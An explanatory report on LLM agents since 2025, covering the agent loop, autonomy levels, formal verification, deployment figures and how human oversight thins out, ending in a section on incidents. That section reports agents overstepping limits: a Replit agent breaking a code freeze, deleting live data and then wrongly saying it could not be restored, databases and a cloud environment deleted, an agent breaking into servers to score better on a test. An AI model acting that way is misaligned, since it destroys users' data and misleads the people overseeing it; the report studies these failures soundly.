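# The rapid deployment of LLM agents since 2025 and the concern about their dangerous behaviour

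## What an LLM agent is, and what it means to be assured of its behaviour

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) in a software loop that lets it choose and carry out actions with tools until it has finished a task. The model is the same kind of program that runs a chatbot, and it takes in text and produces more text. The loop turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. Companies began releasing agents in large numbers in 2025. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use them to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products. Companies released agents faster than anyone could establish how they would behave, which worried both developers and regulators.

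Software agents existed before language models, and engineers could prove some things about how those earlier agents would make decisions. People are uneasy about LLM agents partly because engineers can't prove the same kinds of things about them.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the mechanism as it works in Codex, the coding agent that he and his colleagues build at OpenAI. In outline:

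1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the user's request, general instructions, a description of the computer the agent is working on and a list of the tools the model may call.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action (listing the files in a folder, say).
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
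4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

The model acts only through the harness, which carries out its requests to do things like change files or send emails. This makes the harness the natural place to enforce permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, and when it must stop and ask. These controls may not cover every tool. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a command can reach) applies only to the harness's own tool for running commands. Tools the user has added from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

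A user might ask an agent to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles logins, roughly the example in ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The model first requests the contents of several files, then a run of the project's existing tests to find out which ones fail. With the failures in its prompt, it requests an edit to the code, and the harness makes the edit and runs the tests again. The tests might pass but a linter (a program that checks code for style and common mistakes) report an error. The model then requests another edit and test run, saves the change to the repository (the project's shared store of code), and writes a closing message to the user.

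Nobody scripted that sequence. If the first test run had shown a different failure, the model would probably have edited a different file, and its later steps would have changed too. An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when the record approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues the run from that.

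A trajectory usually ends with a message in which the agent reports what it did, and that message can be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome in its guidance on evaluating agents. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the login bug, the outcome is the state of the repository.

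A chatbot gives people a chance to catch its errors before they take effect, but an agent may not. If a chatbot proposes a bad fix, nothing breaks until the programmer copies the code into a project and runs it. This protection is far from complete, because people do act on bad advice. An agent's bad fix is already in the files by the time its final message appears. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 governments, which found that agents leave humans fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong.

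Product descriptions often fail to distinguish agents from a halfway case that Anthropic calls a workflow. In a workflow, an LLM and its tools follow code paths that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas in an agent the LLM directs its own process and tool use. A workflow for the login bug could run the tests, send the failures to the model, apply whatever edit it suggests, run the tests again, and stop. The model might still suggest a terrible edit, but the programmer knows the five steps and what each can affect, and a tester can go through them one at a time. An agent's steps are determined only as it runs.

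### How much the agent does alone

Two agents with the same model and tools can differ greatly in how often they involve the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes this from how powerful the agent is. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has high autonomy and very little power. An agent that has dozens of tools but asks the user before using any of them is more powerful but less autonomous.

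Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, they use the same example at every level, a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user finds and reads the reports; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request |
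| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user comments and requests changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The agent picks its own datasets, and asks for a password or for a yes to the report's format |
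| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues' main point is that the developer decides how autonomous an agent is, and a very capable agent can sit low on the scale if it is designed to consult the user before it acts. In practice, the developer makes much of that decision in the harness, by setting the checkpoints where it waits for approval.

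The safety of a level-4 agent depends on a person approving its important actions. But someone who has clicked "approve" forty times in an afternoon may no longer be reading the requests, and Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the problems that designers have yet to solve. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If one quick approval is all that stops a level-4 agent from acting as a level-5 agent would, the two carry similar risks, as Feng and colleagues concede.

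Even so, others have found the scale useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It compares them with the levels of driving automation, which are already the basis of rules and industry practice for self-driving cars. A level indicates how often a person has the chance to catch a mistake, but estimating how many mistakes to expect requires separate evidence.

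### Assurance, verification and validation

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in use. Verification and validation both contribute to it. Some workplaces use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters a lot for agents. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, while validation means checking that the specification meets the real need.

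Suppose the specification for the login fix is that every test in the repository passes. An agent could satisfy it by deleting the failing test. The result would pass verification, but users still could not log in. Validation involves noticing that "all tests pass" was a poor way to specify "people can log in again".

Testing gathers evidence by running the system on chosen cases and judging the results. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success that holds up over repeated trials. An agent that fixes a very hard bug once has shown capability, but assurance depends much more on reliability.

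Formal verification uses mathematics instead of sample runs to check a system's behaviour. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes it as establishing whether a formal description of the system satisfies a specification in formal logic. If M is the description and φ is the specification, the goal is to show M ⊨ φ, which means that M satisfies φ.

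Model checking was the main way of doing this for agents. A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state of a finite model and follows every possible next step from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If some path breaks the property, the checker prints that path, which shows an engineer the exact sequence of events that leads to the failure. If no path does, the property holds on every run of the model, including runs that no tester would have thought to try.

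### How engineers checked rule-based agents

The method suited the agents of the 1990s and 2000s because programmers had written their decision-making down as rules. Many followed the belief–desire–intention (BDI) design. Such an agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, long-term goals, and the goals it is currently pursuing, along with a set of plans that say what to do under which beliefs. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot searching a collapsed building, which they represent as a grid. One of its plans amounts to this: if the robot believes it is on a square with no human there, and believes that another square is still unchecked, it marks the present square as empty and moves to the other. A property worth checking for such a robot is

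B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

where B stands for "the robot believes", I for "the robot intends" and ◇ for "at some future moment". If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes that the human is free or intends to free them.

Rubble shifts, sensors fail, and no finite model contains everything that could happen in the building, so Dennis and colleagues narrowed the claim. The ideal guarantee would be □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens (□ means "at all future moments"). They instead check □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This doesn't require predicting the world, because the checker supplies every possible combination of incoming information and explores what the agent would choose in response to each. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions but none of their external effects,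 so a rescue robot with a faulty camera could pass the check and still drive over somebody.

For some of these agents, the model checker can examine the program itself rather than a simplified model that might leave something out. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that examines the same decision-making code the agent will run once deployed. It also suggests translating the logical properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match the system's purpose, a form of validation that the model checker cannot do.

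NASA's Remote Agent is the case that best shows what model checking could add to testing. This program took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for an experiment in May 1999, planning its activities and carrying them out without step-by-step commands from the ground. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe applying a model checker to part of its code in 1997. They reduced about 3,000 lines to a 500-line model, which took around twelve person-weeks. The checker then explored up to 200,000 states in at most twenty seconds a run. This work found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found.

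One of the five involved timing. A task checked for new events and, if it found none, slept until the next one arrived. It missed any event that arrived between the check and the sleep.

Less than a day into the flight experiment, Remote Agent froze because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same timing error, this time in code that nobody had model-checked. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed it. Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, told the reporter McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. Havelund and colleagues then took up a challenge to find the fault without being told where it was. They spent a weekend reading the code and modelling the suspicious part, and their checker reported the deadlock.

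The 1997 work was only a feasibility study, and NASA's formal qualification of Remote Agent relied on conventional testing, which had caught between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months. Havelund and colleagues also made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that an error in the real code would carry over to the model. The check was exhaustive only for the model, which took far longer to write than to check.

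Still, within those limits a model checker could rule out a failure, which testing could not. Regulators and designers valued this for systems in which a fault might bring down an aircraft or start a fire at a chemical plant. A failure that requires an unlikely coincidence of timing can be missed in thousands of test runs and then occur on the first day of use. People who certify such systems want to know that it cannot happen, or at least exactly which assumptions that conclusion depends on.

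A model checker has much less to analyse in an LLM agent, because the agent's decisions come from a neural network instead of a list of plans. Formal methods can so far establish only limited facts about such a system. People who build, buy or regulate LLM agents therefore need to work out what evidence can replace the certainty that model checking offered.

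## How LLM agents were deployed, and how much they were left to do alone

The technical components of LLM agents appeared between June 2023 and the end of 2024, and many of the first commercial agents followed in 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic were competing to offer assistants that work for long stretches with little supervision. Users had also become more willing to let agents run without approving their steps, at least in programming, which has the best data.

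### Function calls, screens and a common protocol

An agent loop needs a model that can request an action in a form that ordinary software can run. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released a fairly reliable way for developers to do this, described in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The developer describes to the model each function it may call and the information that function needs. If a user asks for an email to Anya about coffee next Friday, the model can return a request to call a function named send_email, with the address and text filled in. The developer's code then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, as Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, explained. A program that repeats this exchange until the model has nothing more to request is an agent of the kind Bolin describes.

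OpenAI warned in the same announcement that text fetched by a tool could make the model take unintended actions, and somebody had already demonstrated this. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or buying something. Each of its examples involved a single call, so one confirmation would have been enough, but the advice is much harder to follow when one request sets off a hundred calls.

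Function calling works only where a programmer has written a function. Anthropic removed that limit with computer use, announced on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The model looks at the screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types, so it can try to use any program made for people. It wasn't good at this yet. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, it scored 14.9% when working from screenshots, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%.

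Anthropic called computer use experimental and error-prone, and suggested that developers start with low-risk tasks. It released the feature at this stage to get their feedback. Several companies were already trying it on tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

A month later, on 25 November, the company published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that every new data source had needed its own custom connector. Under the protocol, someone puts an MCP server in front of a file store or a chat system, and any application with an MCP client can use it. If ten applications each need to reach a hundred services, a shared protocol requires ten clients and a hundred servers instead of a thousand separate connectors.

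Anthropic's competitors adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) too. A year later, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers by then. The MCP project's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports over 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, and support in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. But because the main competing products supported the protocol, a developer could write a server once and offer it to most of the market. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's quick growth to its being open from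 the beginning.

The protocol made agents quicker to deploy but made it harder to know what a given agent could do. A developer can test an agent with the connectors it comes with, but users can add others afterwards. In Codex, as the previous section explained, tools of that kind have to enforce their own limits.

### The releases of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that looks at web pages in its own browser and types, clicks and scrolls. OpenAI trained the underlying model to use buttons, menus and text fields, so that, according to its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model did not need website-specific programming interfaces. Early coverage was unenthusiastic, and Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed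 out that every demonstration involved a task that was already easy without an agent, such as buying concert tickets or ordering groceries.

| Date | Release | What it let an agent do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | Function calling (OpenAI) | Request a function that a developer had described |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operate ordinary programs through the screen |
| 25 November 2024 | Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | Reach many tools and data sources through one standard |
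| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Fill in forms, make reservations and shop in its own browser |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | Search the web at length and write a report |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Take on programming tasks from the command line |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) | Act on web pages from inside the user's browser |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Do Operator's work from within ChatGPT |
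| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Act on web pages from inside OpenAI's own browser |
| November 2025 | Agent Factory and Agent 365 (Microsoft) | Work inside a company's systems, on a central register |
| Early 2026 | OpenClaw (open source) | Run on a person's own computer and take orders by chat app |
| September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Act as a personal assistant |
| September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Pursue a user's goals across apps without pausing between requests |
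| October 2026 | Gemini workplace agent (Google) | Create temporary sub-agents that work together for days |
| October 2026 | Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Watch connected apps and raise matters unprompted |

These products differ a lot in what a mistake can affect. Operator worked in its own browser. A coding agent such as Claude Code works on the programmer's files and can run commands. A browser with a built-in agent may already be logged in to the user's email and bank. In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block such browsers for the time being.

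Companies also began to build agents for their own use. At its Ignite conference, Microsoft presented Agent Factory, a programme to help customers move from experiments to working agents, and Agent 365, a control panel for the agents they already had. *Novi ekosustav Microsoftovih AI alata*, an article in the Croatian technology publication Bug, describes a register that gives each agent its own identity and lets administrators isolate unapproved agents, which Microsoft evidently expected some customers to have.

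Public bodies began adopting agents at about the same time. The city of Kyle, Texas, put a Salesforce agent on its non-emergency service line in March 2025. In November the US tax authority announced that it would use Salesforce agents in three offices, including its appeals office, and Staffordshire Police in England announced a trial on non-emergency calls. The US Food and Drug Administration followed in December with agents for its staff, whose uses were to include inspections and pre-market product reviews. An agent that helps with a drug review can do more damage than one that orders groceries, but such announcements rarely specify how much the agent may do on its own.

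Unlike Operator, which waited for a request, the agents of autumn 2026 are designed to work without one. Dots run on their own cloud computers and can manage a project as it changes, for instance by updating a sales proposal when the customer's needs shift, according to Reuters' *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Google's agent can work on behalf of a whole team and split a job among sub-agents over several days, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). Claude Duet checks a user's email, calendar and other apps every few hours and gets in touch when it finds something that needs attention. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that it connects to more than 6,000 outside apps, which suggests that the connector problem of 2024 had eased considerably.

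### Longer runs and METR's time horizon

Besides having these connections, agents had to complete long tasks reliably before they were worth delegating to. Small improvements in accuracy per step make a large difference to this. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p and can never recover from an error, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it takes about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time. Real agents recover from some errors (a failed test run often leads to a better edit), and their errors aren't independent, so this calculation only roughly explains why progress on long tasks could be so quick.

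METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with what it calls a time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. An agent then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

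| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR issued a correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is best read as a lower bound.

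A five-hour 50% horizon means that an agent succeeds at about half the tasks that would take a person five hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, since the agent may finish much faster, or fail. A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for leaving an agent unsupervised. Still, by late 2025 a programmer could hand over an afternoon's work and have a fair chance of getting something usable, whereas a model with a horizon of a few minutes needs its user back almost at once.

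### How widely organisations use agents

In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 62% of companies were at least experimenting with agents. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The 40% can't be compared with the 62%, because it counts only large firms and excludes those still experimenting.

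Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects showing activity by coding agents on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. It also reports that people who use Claude Code do so for an average of 20 hours a week. GitHub counts 1.1 million public repositories that import a kit for working with language models, up 178% in a year, but these include ordinary chatbots and other programs that aren't agents.

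OpenAI claimed more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work in September 2026. Reuters compared this with about 5 million in June, but the June figure was for Codex alone, so neither product necessarily grew sevenfold.

There is less evidence that all this use pays off. In 2026, 37% of companies told McKinsey that AI had some effect on their earnings before interest and tax, no more than the year before, even though more large firms had scaled up their agents. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that few companies with agents had seen a return on the investment. Large organisations often take years to get value from new software, so it may just be too early to see an effect on earnings. Still, companies seem to have been adopting agents more for the results they expected than for results they had seen.

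In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks in their own repositories, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. They had expected to be 24% faster with the tools, and afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about programmers' speed in late 2026. The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed is probably the more lasting result, because most adoption surveys depend on what users believe about their tools.

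Progress outside programming was slower. Nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic observed on its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* slightly overstates the gap in its title, since about half the calls came from elsewhere and the data cover one company whose models are especially popular with programmers. But agents still had trouble in October 2026 with the everyday errands shown in the Operator demonstrations. Anthropic acknowledged that Duet was less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

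### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

Adoption figures don't measure how closely people watch their agents. The most detailed evidence on this is probably Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the company's public API, made by agents that thousands of customers had built. This sample is broad, but the researchers could not reassemble the individual calls into runs. The second is Claude Code, where they could follow entire sessions, but only in one product used mostly for programming.

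Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the records themselves, so Claude classified them, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person seemed to be involved. The researchers compared its classifications with internal data where they could.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may reflect a larger and more varied set of users (the user base doubled between January and mid-February) and people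 returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The rise was smooth, without jumps when a new model came out. The researchers take this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also starting to trust the agent and give it more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

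The study concludes from this that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's later task suite gives the 320 minutes in the table above), but cautions that the two figures measure different things. The gap also looks less like wasted potential because the METR figure allows failure half the time. A user may be right to check in after forty minutes on a task that the agent has an even chance of getting wrong.

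By default, Claude Code requires approval for every action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

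That seems plausible, but the figures could also mean that experienced users interrupt the agent less often per action. Interruptions are counted per turn, and a turn can contain far more actions when nobody has to approve them. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of turns rather than 5% means slightly fewer interruptions per action. The sample covers users who joined after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions had averaged several a day. Such enthusiasts may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

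Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic considers stopping to ask a safety property worth training for, but admits that it doesn't know whether the agent stops at the right moments. A count of questions also leaves out the times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

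On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. When the researchers checked its classifications by hand, it was nearly always right that no person was involved. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

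Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person somewhere in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million calls.

The study also scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Most were low in risk, but some groups scored higher, such as retrieving patients' medical records (4.4 for risk) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6). Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy. The researchers couldn't tell whether those trades were real, and they suspect many of the riskiest actions were part of security tests. They expect risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread beyond software.

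### Why approving every step gives way

If every tool call needs approval and each decision takes ten seconds, a user spends half a minute approving three calls and almost seventeen minutes approving a hundred. The user also has to be present for each request, because the agent stops until it gets an answer. At some point, supervising the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic gives this growing burden as one of two likely explanations for the lower human involvement in complex tasks. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence anyway.

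Programmers describe the same pressure. One interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another felt that following the agent too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. A few interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show why a log full of approvals might be weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked.

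An organisation can check whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they change or reject a request, and whether they notice a seriously wrong proposal planted among ordinary ones. The system blocks the planted action before it can take effect. Anthropic's study recorded whether people approved or interrupted, but did not test whether they would have caught a mistake.

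The study nevertheless denies that experienced users have given up oversight. Interruptions rose along with auto-approval, when they should have fallen if users had simply stopped paying attention. The study argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument deserves some caution, because Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people are comfortable leaving it to work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, similarly interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form with experience. It also considers approval of individual actions to be getting harder to sustain, and cites Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight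 harder and gives users a reason to do less of it.

Once people stop approving each step, oversight depends on whether they can see enough to intervene in time. According to the footnotes to Anthropic's study, software is unusually easy to supervise because one can run it, test it and compare versions before release. Someone who delegates a legal or medical task may need as much expertise to check the result as to produce it. Even in software, only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents had done. Developers can supervise an agent without a log if they watch it work, but not if they leave it running overnight.

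The same survey found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. One would expect roughly the opposite if people matched their supervision to the danger of the task. Habit seems to play a large part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that teams agree on permissions, and suggests that harnesses sort actions by risk, allowing minor ones, requiring approval for risky ones and always blocking a few.

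The newest consumer agents generally ask users to approve only some actions. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees. An automated classifier gives approval for other actions, according to The Indian Express. Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, and users can add their own rules. These designs save people's attention for the requests that need it, but they rely on software to identify those requests. If the classifier mistakes a harmful action for a routine one, no person is asked to approve it.

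### Who decides what in a coding session

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

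This division makes step-by-step approval seem odd, because people must review the very decisions they chose to delegate. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about sixteen when the agent made most of the planning decisions as well.

People who knew the subject delegated more. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, a prompt typically led to five actions, compared with twelve for experts. Novices achieved a success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. These figures probably understate how often the agent was useful, because many successful sessions leave no such evidence, and the more knowledgeable users had at least partial success in over 90% of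 sessions. The results give some support to the view that people who let an agent do more are often the ones best able to direct it. However, this study rated users' knowledge of the task, while the February study counted their past sessions, and someone can have run 750 sessions without knowing much about the database the agent is changing.

Over those months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A bad deployment can reach customers immediately, whereas a bad edit to a file usually has no effect until someone runs or releases it.

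All these sessions were interactive, with a person sending prompts. Claude Code can also run without a person, as part of an automated process. Anthropic says such runs make up a substantial share of activity, but that it has not yet developed a way to measure them.

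## What deployed and tested agents did that nobody asked for

From mid-2025, users, developers and outside researchers reported more and more cases of agents deleting, publishing, buying or breaking into things without being asked. The causes and remedies differ. If an agent wipes a database using access its owner gave it, the owner can fix much of the problem by giving it less access, but it is much less clear what would have stopped an agent that broke into a stranger's servers to do better on a test. US guidance of October 2026 reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that breach the limits on an agent's task or oversight without instruction from an operator or an attacker. Several of the cases here are probably too minor to qualify.

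### Damage done with permissions the agent already had

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing for the time being (a code freeze). According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of failures involving AI, the agent ran destructive commands anyway and lost live data. By Lemkin's account, the data included records of more than 1,200 business executives. The agent wrongly told him that it couldn't restore them, but he got them back. He discovered the damage quickly because he was working with the agent when it happened. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live databases from the ones agents work on.

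The freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, and nothing in the harness stopped the agent from writing to the live database.

According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent deleted PocketOS's whole live database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. PocketOS runs a management platform for rental businesses. The agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted PocketOS's customers. The loss is not in doubt, but an AI system wrote the OECD's summary, so its explanation of the cause deserves some caution.

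Sometimes the agent's steps were reasonable given the information it had. In July 2026 a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up after them, but the test settings mistakenly pointed to his live database, so the cleanup emptied its table of users. A human contractor might have made the same mistake, but perhaps would first have questioned why a test database contained real users. The AI Incident Database lists this incident next to another deletion, which the user stopped partway through. OpenAI acknowledged the reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

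The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that somebody had misconfigured the access controls and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

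These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the access controls made the deletion possible even if the agent decided to carry it out. Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in emphasising the access controls. But it's right to look there for a remedy, since an agent without permission to delete a live environment can't delete one through poor judgement.

People don't always know what they have permitted. Mint reports that in September 2026 Meta's assistant, Muse, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had thought Muse would check with him before accepting an offer, but then realised he had chosen "Always" when it asked for permission. Meta said the agent had stayed within its privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer.

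### Going beyond the task in ordinary use

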